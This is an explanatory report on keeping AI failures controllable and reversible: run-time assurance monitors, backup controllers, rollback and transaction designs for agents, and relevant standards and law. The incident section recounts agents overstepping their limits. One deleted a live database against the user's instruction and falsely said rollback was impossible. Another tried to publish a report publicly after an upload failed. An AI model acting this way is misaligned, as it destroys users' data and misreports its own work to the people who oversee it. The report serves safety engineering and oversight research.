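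The formula also explains why Auto GCAS waits so long. As the ground gets closer, q approaches certainty and C approaches zero, so the case for acting gets stronger until there is too little room to pull up. A reactor can shut down much earlier because M is small compared with L. Urgency matters because it lowers C, but a low C does not justify a dangerous action based on an unreliable alarm.

### With neither a safe state nor a way back

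Auto GCAS comes closest to justifying machine authority under these conditions. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and nobody can undo a crash. But if the system did not act, the pilot would almost certainly die within seconds, so even an imperfect pull-up is better than none. The system also takes control only briefly and puts the aircraft on a safer path, which gives the pilot more time to act.

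A driverless car travelling fast in heavy traffic may also be unable to reach a safe state in time, and a death on the road is irreversible. The argument for letting it act without a human's final say is instead that human drivers also kill people and the measured injury rate is lower with the AI. That argument requires a fair comparison with the drivers the AI replaces. It also assumes that one failure affects only a few people, but a faulty software update could cause the same error in thousands of cars before anyone withdraws it.

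Neither justification would cover an AI with lasting control over something like a large dam, where one wrong decision could kill thousands and there are too few real emergencies to measure its failure rate. It might still be right to let a device open a gate when the water is about to overtop the dam, if doing nothing would certainly be worse. That exception would cover one emergency action with known effects, but not letting the AI decide every day how much water to hold back.

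## How can a system be built so that an AI failure stays controllable?

An owner who cannot show that an AI is reliable enough to run a plant alone may still be able to use it, as long as the AI is in charge only while something simpler could put its mistakes right. Engineers call this run-time assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents in engineering, traces to work by Sha in 2001. As Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, it has three parts: a high-performing controller that nobody has verified, a simpler backup controller, and a safety monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In each control cycle:

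1. Sensors measure the state of the system.
2. The AI proposes a command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety.
4. If it could, the AI's command takes effect. If not, the backup takes over.
5. The AI regains control once the system is well away from danger, or once a person allows it.

The monitor does not need to assess whether the AI's command is good, and the backup can be much worse than the AI at the ordinary job. A backup for a delivery robot might only be able to stop it. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose of this design is to limit the AI's authority, not to make the AI verifiable.

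According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a practical advantage of this arrangement is that checking the monitor and the backup gets no harder as the AI becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check when they update the AI. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the AI itself. Auto GCAS, the fighter system that pulls up by itself, also uses run-time assurance, but it monitors a human pilot instead of an AI.

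### How late can the monitor switch?

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to identify which states the system can still recover from, as well as which ones are already accidents.

Suppose the AI issues a dangerous command at time zero. The monitor needs some time to detect the danger, the system needs some time to switch, and the backup needs some time to make things safe. If nothing intervened, the harm would begin after a time t_hazard. The arrangement works only if:

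$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

The engineers have to use the longest possible times on the left and the shortest possible times on the right, because an arrangement that is fast enough on average will sometimes be too slow.

For a vehicle heading towards a wall, the condition becomes a distance. Let v be its speed, a its braking deceleration, d its distance from the wall and τ the time for detection and switching. The vehicle travels vτ before the brakes act and v²/2a while they slow it down, so the monitor must switch while:

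$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} < d$$

The rover that Nesti and colleagues tested could travel at about 3 metres per second, and its distance sensor gave a new reading every tenth of a second. If, for illustration, it brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a slippery floor, it needs about 2.6 metres to stop from full speed but only 0.7 metres from half that speed. Limiting the speed near obstacles therefore lets the monitor intervene much closer to an obstacle and still prevent a collision.

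One bad command can also take the system from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the monitor's next check. Nesti and colleagues therefore say a monitor should predict the next state instead of checking only the present one. They left this step out of their pendulum test because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable states was very cautious.

A cautious design may let the AI use only part of the system's real capability. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this loss by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and choosing between them as conditions change. They report that the robot stayed safe both when they deliberately introduced faults and when its main controller was an AI that had learned by imitating examples.

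### What the backup has to do

Sometimes the monitor only needs to limit the AI's commands. The rover had three zones around obstacles. The safe controller capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the next. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the AI could drive again.

Stopping is the simplest backup, but some systems cannot stop safely. A backup system can instead fly an aeroplane in circles through clear air or put a spacecraft into an orbit that avoids collisions. Hobbs and colleagues treat such repeating paths as safe because the vehicle can stay on them without drifting into danger. It can do so only until its fuel runs out, so designers also have to plan what happens next. A waterworks cannot interrupt its supply for long either, so its backup should be a simple dosing rule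 that can run for days, with a pump and power supply that don't depend on the AI.

A backup can also cause an accident if it acts at the wrong moment. Auto GCAS must not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling. If its navigation equipment failed, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own equipment and does not act when a part it relies on has failed. Two simple checks that Hobbs and colleagues mention are whether each component is still sending a regular signal and whether its readings are plausible.

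The designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the system may keep switching between the AI and the backup. The monitor can instead wait until the safety margin is larger or a person approves. Requiring approval suits faults that need investigation, but someone with the necessary skill has to be available. A backup that can keep the plant safe for a day gives that person time to find the fault, while one that can do so for only 30 seconds leaves the plant relying on a surprised operator again.

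*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) allows developers to set lower requirements for a learned component when parts that do not use machine learning can also do its work. It requires them to allow for problems such as automation bias when a person is the fallback.

### Tests on a pendulum, a rover and a fighter

Nesti and colleagues built two versions of their arrangement. The first balanced a pendulum upright on a motorised arm, a standard test because the pendulum falls quickly if the controller makes a mistake. A small neural network controlled the arm, with a conventional controller as backup. The monitor calculated an index that was zero when the pendulum was balanced and one at the edge of the region from which, according to their model, the backup could certainly recover. The backup took over when the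 index reached one and returned control to the network only when it had fallen to 0.1, which prevented rapid switching.

When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control, and the backup took over and steadied the pendulum. The software had 4 milliseconds for each control cycle. In 10,000 measurements, the complete exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest only just met the deadline. The monitor also checked whether the network's answers were arriving on time, so a frozen network would trigger the backup.

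The second version drove the rover along a corridor about 20 metres long. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more and came closer to the walls, but the safe controller limited its speed and it completed the course without a collision. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but there were far too few to estimate a failure rate.

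A test on a full-sized aircraft appears in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026). In September 2024, they flew a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. It can supervise an AI, but in these flights it supervised a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails does not switch abruptly to the backup. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

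$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

The weight λ is close to zero far from a limit and rises to one at the edge of the region where the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. The backup was a level 180-degree turn.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points. It kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb and dive past those altitudes, and it stopped him from crossing a virtual fence. However, the jet exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the engineers had modeled. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the lower altitude limit, and Guardrails sometimes acted earlier than necessary.

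A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed every limit can stand in for a faulty AI in a demanding test of the monitor, because the monitor responds to a dangerous command the same way whether a pilot or an AI issues it. But the pilot could not imitate a fault that also gives the monitor false data, such as a wrong altitude reading.

### A dose limiter at the waterworks

Suppose the hypothetical waterworks installs a separately built dose limiter instead of relying on its operator to catch bad doses. Every 15 minutes, the limiter measures the flow and cloudiness of the river water and looks up the lowest and highest acceptable dose. If the AI's dose is within that range, the pump delivers it. If it isn't, or if the AI sends nothing, the limiter sets a cautious dose from a fixed table.

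The limiter also catches the unchanged dose in the storm, because it checks every dose and mud in the water raises the minimum it accepts. It checks each dose before the pump delivers it, so there is no bad water to deal with afterwards.

The limiter fails to stop one bad dose in 100. The staff still drain 90% of the bad batches that get past it, so one dangerous dose in 1,000 reaches the taps. With the same tolerable rate of one harmful release in 10,000 years, the AI's limit is:

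$$F_{\max} = \frac{1/10{,}000}{0.01 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{10} \text{ per year}$$

The AI is now allowed one dangerous dose every 10 years, compared with one every 100 years when an operator catches 90% of them. By the rule of three, 30 plant-years without a failure would support the 10-year limit, and a company with ten plants could collect them in three years. The limit is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous doses per hour, which is slightly too lenient for the SIL 1 band, so the plant avoids the high integrity levels at which AIST advises a redesign.

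The limiter needs evidence too, but much less. If engineers feed it 300 bad doses under varied conditions and it stops them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that it fails no more than about once in 100 demands. They can also read its table line by line, which they cannot usefully do with the AI's learned parameters.

The AI described earlier would still not be good enough. It sets about ten dangerous doses a year, so even with the limiter and the drain, a harmful release would happen about once in 100 years. To use that AI, the company would need a limiter that fails only once in 10,000 demands, and about 30,000 successful tests to support that claim.

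### One muddy sensor

These figures assume that the limiter fails independently of the AI. Suppose the company connects both to the same cloudiness sensor to save money. If mud covers the sensor, the limiter gets the same false reading as the AI and accepts a dose that is too low.

Let s be the share of dangerous doses whose cause also blinds the limiter. It misses all of those and one in 100 of the others:

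$$1-C = s + 0.01\,(1-s)$$

If s is 10%, the limiter misses about 11% of the bad doses instead of 1%. That makes it slightly worse than the operator it replaced. The loss is greater still if the staff use the same sensor to decide whether to drain the tank:

| What shares the sensor (s = 10%) | Bad doses that reach the taps | AI's limit | Failure-free plant-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 | One in 10 years | 30 |
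| AI and limiter | About 1 in 92 | One in about 110 years | About 330 |
| AI, limiter and staff | About 1 in 10 | One in about 1,000 years | About 3,000 |

In the last case, the company has both a limiter and the drain, but the AI still has to be about as reliable as it would with only an operator who catches 90%. A better limiter would hardly help, because it would still miss every dose when the sensor was wrong. Even if s were only 1%, the AI's limit would be about 11 times as strict as without the shared sensor.

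The rover had the same weakness. Its neural network and its monitor both used distances from one LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If the LiDAR had missed an obstacle, neither would have stopped the rover. Nesti and colleagues chose a LiDAR because it measures distance directly and is more dependable for that purpose than a camera.

A second copy of the same sensor would protect the waterworks against a broken wire but not against mud. Shared software has a similar problem. *GURU* reports that the main common-cause concern in digital control systems at nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous systems, also recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. The waterworks could measure the chlorine left in the treated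 water, which falls if mud is using it up. It could also compare the cloudiness reading with a rain gauge. If the water reads as clear after a day of heavy rain, the limiter should raise the dose and call somebody to look at the river.

### Introducing the AI in stages

The company doesn't have 30 plant-years of evidence on the first day. The earlier formula for the gap that testing leaves shows what it can do in the meantime. After T failure-free plant-years, control and reversal together may let through no more than a share T/30,000 of the bad doses. The company can therefore start with more safeguards and remove some as T grows:

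1. In a trial that does not affect the water, the AI calculates doses but the old method sets them. Ten works would collect three plant-years in under four months.
2. The evidence then supports a failure rate below one a year, so no more than one bad dose in 10,000 may get through. The limiter and the drain let through one in 1,000. The AI may control the pump if an operator also catches 90% of the bad doses that the limiter misses.
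3. After 30 failure-free plant-years, the limiter and the drain are enough, and the operator no longer has to watch each dose.

The calculation gives the earliest possible dates, and the company may have to wait longer. Four dry months would show little about how the AI handles storms, so the first stage should last until it has faced several. The operator is also likely to pay less attention if the second stage continues without failures, so the company should test him with simulated failures. If the AI sets a dangerous dose at any stage, the company should return to more supervision and restart the count. An update to the AI usually restarts the count too, but the tests of the limiter remain valid.

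Singletary and colleagues also worked up to their flights in stages. They developed the method on small drones and tuned the jet's backup in simulations. They then tested it with a human pilot on board, although an AI can also fly the jet.

### How standards divide the requirement

ISO 26262 lets car makers divide a safety requirement between two parts if either part can meet it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. The standard calls this ASIL decomposition. If ordinary quality management counts as 0, ASIL A as 1 and so on up to 4 for ASIL D, the two parts' levels must add up to the original. An ASIL D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D and ordinary quality management.

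An AI that steers a car can be built in a way that resembles the Simplex architecture. The AI then needs only ordinary quality management, while the monitor and its backup must meet ASIL D, the strictest safety level in ISO 26262. In general, the standard recommends giving the higher level to the safety mechanism, which is usually smaller and simpler than the function it protects. The car maker must also show that a single cause, such as a fault in a shared sensor or power supply, cannot make both parts fail.

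The rule divides the rigour of the development work, but doesn't show that the failure rates multiply as they did at the waterworks. The target for random hardware faults still applies to the two parts together. Ordinary quality management also sets no limit on how often the AI may fail. The designers should set one themselves, because a poor AI might need the monitor every day when they expected it to be needed once a year.

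Several newer documents deal with AI specifically. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that an AI controls, and AI used to develop safety functions. The dose limiter belongs to the second group. The protective measures in the report include mechanisms that detect when to switch away from the AI, supervision that keeps a system within safe limits, and diverse redundancy. As a technical report, it gives guidance but imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a more formal specification, TS 22440, to build on it.

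TR 5469 also warns about continual learning. As an AI learns from more and more common cases, its behaviour can become less suited to rare but real ones and drift from what engineers tested. For example, an AI that keeps learning from calm rivers could get worse in storms while its average accuracy improves.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, addresses the controllability of automated AI systems. It defines controllability as the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene, not the probability that they succeed. It covers whether a controller can observe the system's state, how control passes from one controller to another, what resources the transfer takes, and how to deal with uncertainty during it. An engineer needs this information to estimate the times in the switching condition.

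ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It covers errors caused by the limits of what an AI has learned, as well as by faulty software or hardware, and calls for a safety argument supported by evidence. In aviation, ASTM F3269-21 deals directly with run-time assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for such systems.

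### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor can check only what its designers can specify, but in a few cases they can specify everything. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct advice is already in a huge table. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less memory. The researchers compared the two at every entry and stored the network's errors in a small additional table, which overrides the network whenever one of those entries comes up.

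The best networks matched at least 97% of the table, and the small tables corrected the rest, so the combined system matches the table at every point. This does not prove that the system is right between those points, or that the table's advice is always good. The waterworks couldn't use this method because nobody has a complete table of correct doses. Its limiter can reject doses that are clearly too high or too low, but it can't detect a wrong dose within that range.

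Commands that are each acceptable can also lead to a bad result together. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that vehicle monitors mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, and do not usually check whether a command will leave the vehicle enough energy or time to complete its journey. Similarly, a limiter that checks one dose at a time would not prevent the slow corrosion described earlier unless its designers added a limit on the total.

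The limiter can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly rejects one good dose in 1,000, it will do so about 35 times a year. At the AI's permitted failure rate, that is about 350 false alarms for each real one. This may be acceptable if the limiter only replaces a good dose with a slightly less efficient one. If it closed the tank's outlet each time, the town would lose its water 35 times a year, and the staff would probably disconnect the limiter. Hobbs and colleagues cite one pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably have made pilots turn it off.

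Mistakes of perception are the hardest errors to monitor. A simple distance sensor can detect something in front of a car, but not that a person at the roadside is about to step out. No simple device can check whether the eye-screening AI has missed early disease in a photograph, because the device would itself have to be good at recognising the disease. A second AI could help, but the same photographs are likely to be difficult for both.

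A monitor does almost nothing to make such errors controllable, even if it works well on others. The designers can use a different kind of sensor, limit the AI to conditions where its perception is dependable, or have a specialist check some of the results. For the errors that remain, they have to show that the AI itself is reliable enough.

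## How can an AI system's actions be made reversible?

If neither a person nor a safety monitor stops an AI's mistake, someone may still be able to undo it. This is rarely possible in physical plants but often possible in software, because a computer can keep a copy of almost anything it changes. Most work on reversal therefore concerns AI agents that edit files, change databases and manage the computers behind online services.

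### Undoable, compensable and final actions

An action is undoable if people can restore the earlier state, as with an edit to a file whose old version still exists. It is compensable if a later action can offset its effect, as when a shop refunds a wrong charge. It is final if nothing can offset it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as final if offsetting it would cost too much.

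In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long database job, which they called a saga, into short steps, each with a compensating step. If the job fails partway, the computer runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes recent agent systems that work the same way.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. It can get a refund on the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot unsend the confirmation email. Resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point is always possible, but this doesn't cancel the hotel, and the agent might then book it again.

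The same command can belong to different classes depending on what copies exist and when somebody notices the mistake. Suppose the company that runs the waterworks uses a database of 200,000 phone numbers to warn households when the water is unsafe. Staff ask an agent to remove duplicate records, of which there are about 4,000. The agent wrongly treats everyone at the same street address as one household and deletes 34,000 records, mostly of people who live in flats.

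| When the staff notice | What they can do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Before the database makes the deletion permanent | Cancel it | Undoable |
| The next day, with a copy from the night before | Copy the missing records back | Undoable, with some work |
| A year later, after newer copies have replaced the old ones | Ask the households for their numbers again | Compensable, slowly |
| After the company has sent out a warning | Restore the numbers, but not the warning that people missed | Final for those people |

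### Copies and transactions

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. If the company takes one at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the records at 5 p.m., restoring the whole database would also erase 15 hours of legitimate changes. The staff can avoid this by copying back only the missing records, or by replaying a log of all changes up to the moment before the deletion.

Restoring an earlier state can be very fast. In 15 trials reported in *Cordon* (2026), undoing an agent's changes to files took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. Restoring a large database takes longer, but the time people need to notice the mistake will often matter more.

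A transaction is a group of changes that a database commits (makes permanent) together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task, which commits only if the result meets the task's conditions and breaks none of the rules that must always hold. Otherwise, the system rolls the changes back or compensates for them.

The water company could require that the agent delete no more than 5,000 records and leave at least one number for every flat. The deletion of 34,000 records fails both checks, so the database cancels it before the warning system is affected. Someone other than the agent should write these checks, because an agent that mistakes neighbours for duplicates might repeat the mistake in the checks.

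*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for agents, offers two ways to undo a database change. The user can hold the transaction open until they have seen the result. This guarantees that they can cancel it, but it slows the database down and other users may have to wait. Alternatively, the language model can write a second command that reverses the original one. Other people can then keep working, but the reverse command may be wrong, so *GoEX* first tests both commands on a small imitation of the database.

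A command that reverses the deletion would also need the 34,000 deleted numbers, so the agent would have to save them beforehand. Patil and colleagues propose the same precaution for email, with the system saving a local copy of a message before deleting it. They published a design and working software but did not measure how often the undo succeeds.

### Delayed execution and staged release

A system can also delay an action it could not undo. At the water company, the agent could mark records for deletion in 30 days instead of deleting them at once. The warning system has to keep using the marked numbers during that time. If it skips them immediately, the delay protects the data but not the people in the flats. Somebody also has to look at the list before the 30 days end.

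Atomix delays individual actions within a task. It carries out reversible actions immediately, so the holiday agent gets a real confirmation from the hotel. It holds the email and notifies the agent that the message is queued. Atomix sends the email only when the whole booking commits. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the hotel and discards the email.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with 500 messages that should not have been sent because the task behind them had failed or been cancelled. Atomix sent none of them, and in a comparison test it delivered all 500 valid messages. A system that relied only on compensation sent 80% of the invalid messages, and one that restarted from saved checkpoints sent 40%. Two older methods also sent none, but they required programmers to write more code for each tool.

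In another test, agents handled simulated customer-service tasks for a shop while the researchers made tool calls fail with a probability of 30%. The agents completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind when they used Atomix, and 16 when they restarted from checkpoints. None of the other methods completed more than two. Failures were especially troublesome when a tool completed an action but failed before returning a result. An agent that tries again may charge a customer twice, so Atomix gives each action an identifying key that lets it recognise a repeat.

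These results depend on people classifying the actions correctly. When the researchers deliberately labelled the email as reversible, Atomix sent 60% of the invalid messages. It also can't control an action that bypasses it, or guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. For example, an email that should follow a payment can fail permanently after Atomix has released the payment.

Staged release limits the damage a mistake can do before anyone notices. The company could first let the agent clean up one district with 2,000 records. If the agent deletes 340 records there when the staff expected about 40, they can stop it before it touches the other 198,000. The district has to resemble the rest of the town, because a district with no flats would not reveal this mistake. A small trial can also miss rare errors. If an error affects one record in 10,000, there is about an 82% chance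 that it affects none of the first 2,000.

### Automatic rollback

A system can also undo its own changes when they make things worse, provided it can measure "worse". Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. Before each attempted repair, STRATUS records the state of the service and calculates the severity of the fault:

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

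A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w set how much each counts. The agents may then run up to 20 commands. If the severity afterwards is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes them in reverse order.

In one of the paper's examples, a repair uses a faulty version of a program and the severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair and the severity returns to 15. In another, the severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. The rule compares only the severity at the start and the end, so customers of a live service could still suffer while it was at 18.

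STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot undo, or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not catch every destructive command and that a perfect undo is difficult in complicated systems.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in one benchmark when it could undo a failed attempt and try again. It solved three when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt, and two when it had a single attempt. The sample is small, but the results suggest that undoing a failed repair makes the next attempt much more likely to work. STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in a second benchmark, though on eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected programs, whereas many real faults would come back.

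Automatic rollback might not help the water company. Deleting 34,000 phone numbers doesn't break any machines or set off any alerts, so a severity score like this one would stay the same. The company would need to measure the actual loss, for example by tracking the share of known flats for which it has a phone number.

Few agents can reverse their effects in any of these ways. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined and that undoing outside effects, such as payments, was rarer still. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that the evidence for reliability practices in agent applications, including rollback, comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, and that only one study covers agents in production.

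### How many actions are final, and who checks them?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), which provides the best available count of irreversible actions, examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that use Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

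Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Some of the actions may also have been simulated. The 0.8% is the rate for single actions, and the rate for whole jobs could be much higher. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The figure also counts a wrong email the same as the loss of a company's only database.

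About eight in every 1,000 actions are irreversible, so a person who approved only those would see far fewer requests than one who had to approve every action. This supports reserving human approval for irreversible actions, which Singapore's guidance on agents also recommends.

People seem to check permission requests poorly when they see many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

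An AI classifier that checks each command before it runs blocked 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it let through. A person reviewing commands after the classifier would therefore have caught about 5% of the dangerous commands it missed, much less than the 13.6% that the testers rejected overall. An engineer estimating how much protection the classifier and a human reviewer provide together needs to use the 5% rate for the reviewer.

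Anthropic, which ran the study, sells the product. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people might be more careful with their own data. But even the testers who had seen few requests approved most of the dangerous commands, so making requests rarer may not be enough. The information in each request may matter too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, although many of those rejections may have nothing to do with danger.

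Before the water company's agent permanently erases the marked records, its request should include both the number it will erase, 34,000, and the number the staff expected, 4,000. The command alone might look the same whether it deletes the right records or the wrong ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

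### Two deletions and an outage

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. Although he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

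Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, the safeguard that had been missing. Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing such instructions through permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. The agent's false claim about the rollback also shows why people should not rely on an agent to tell them whether its mistake is reversible.

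Anthropic's incident log includes a smaller deletion, in which an employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the employee may have meant only the copies on their own computer. No safeguard checked whether the vague request covered a destructive action. If a colleague still has a copy of a deleted branch, they can usually restore it.

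The cause of a 13-hour outage at Amazon in December 2025 is disputed. The outage affected a service that customers in part of mainland China use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused it by deleting and recreating part of a live system. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, that the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that the involvement of AI was a coincidence.

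Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's account suggest that much the same safeguards were missing. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. Requiring a second person's approval, as Amazon later did for access to live systems, might also have prevented it. Recreating the deleted system was a form of reversal, but it could not undo the 13-hour disruption to customers.

### What a rollback cannot restore

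Some effects can't be undone, however good the software is. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but a classifier blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, deleting the page would not have removed any copies that other people had already made. Similarly, a bank may be able to reverse a mistaken payment while the money is still in the recipient's account, but once the recipient has spent it, the sender may have to go to court to recover it.

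A rollback cannot undo injuries or physical damage. If an agent changes the settings of a chlorine pump, a rollback restores the settings within seconds, but it does not remove the chlorine already added to the water. If a wrong setting burns out the pump's motor, the staff have to replace the motor. An engineer therefore has to classify an action by its effects outside the computer as well as by the data it changes.

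Backups also fail as a safeguard if the agent can delete them. Let r be the probability that a restoration works when the backup exists, and d the share of destructive failures in which the agent also destroys the backup. The reversibility is then:

$$R = r\,(1-d)$$

If r is 99% and the agent can't change or delete the backups, the company permanently loses data in one destructive failure out of 100. If the agent also destroys the backups in 10% of those failures, the figure rises to about 11 out of 100. This is the same weakness as the muddy sensor that gives false readings to both the AI and its dose limiter. STRATUS's practice of moving files to a backup volume also has this weakness, unless something prevents the agent from emptying that volume.

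The company can keep d close to zero by storing backups under a separate account whose password the agent does not have, and by blocking all deletions from that storage for a fixed period. It can measure r by practising restorations. By the rule of three, about 300 restorations without a failure would support a claim that r is at least 99%. A company that has never restored anything from its backups has no evidence for any value of r.

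## What do laws and official guidance require?

The company that runs the invented waterworks might install a dose limiter, a drain and protected backups so that it can use a less reliable AI. A regulator might also require such safeguards, or insist that a person make the final decision. Much of the most specific advice is voluntary, and the main binding law is fairly general.

That law is the European Union's AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is advice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance on AI agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The EU's aviation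 safety agency, EASA, classifies AI by how much authority people keep over it, and the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper in 2024. None of these sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures for an AI component:

| Instrument | Human final say? | Do duties depend on controllability or reversibility? | Numerical target? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rarely; supervision is usually enough | Partly; oversight must suit the risk and autonomy | None; the developer sets thresholds | Yes, but the main duties have not started |
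| CISA's guidance | Recommended where AI actively controls a plant | It recommends a fallback, but no graded duties | None | No |
| IMDA's framework | Recommended before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Yes, both affect how much autonomy an agent should have | None | No |
| EASA's AI levels | Depends on the level | They follow human authority | None specific to AI | No, but aircraft certification is |
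| Nuclear regulators' paper | No general rule | It weighs autonomy against consequences | None specific to AI | No, but nuclear licences are |

### Which systems the EU law covers

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants aren't on the list, so an AI system in one of them is normally high-risk only if it is a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as pressure equipment, or a safety component of such a product.

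The *EU AI Act* (2024) doesn't make clear whether the dosing AI is a safety component. Its definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, which fits the dosing AI. But its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as things the service could run without, such as a water-pressure monitor, and a waterworks can't run without dosing.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains two new rules on what counts as a safety component. Under the first, an AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, is not a safety component. Under the second, an AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The water company would therefore struggle to avoid the Act by arguing that its AI only saves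 chlorine.

A good operator or limiter doesn't obviously change this classification, because it depends on what a failure would endanger, not on how often it would be stopped. However, a use on the list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because the AI only does preparatory work. An AI that compiles last month's doses for a report would probably be exempt, but one that proposes the next dose for an operator to accept probably would not, because its proposal influences what goes into the water.

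The Act leaves out some of the hardest cases in the debate about human responsibility. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes. For cars and aircraft, most of its requirements take effect only through the separate laws on those vehicles.

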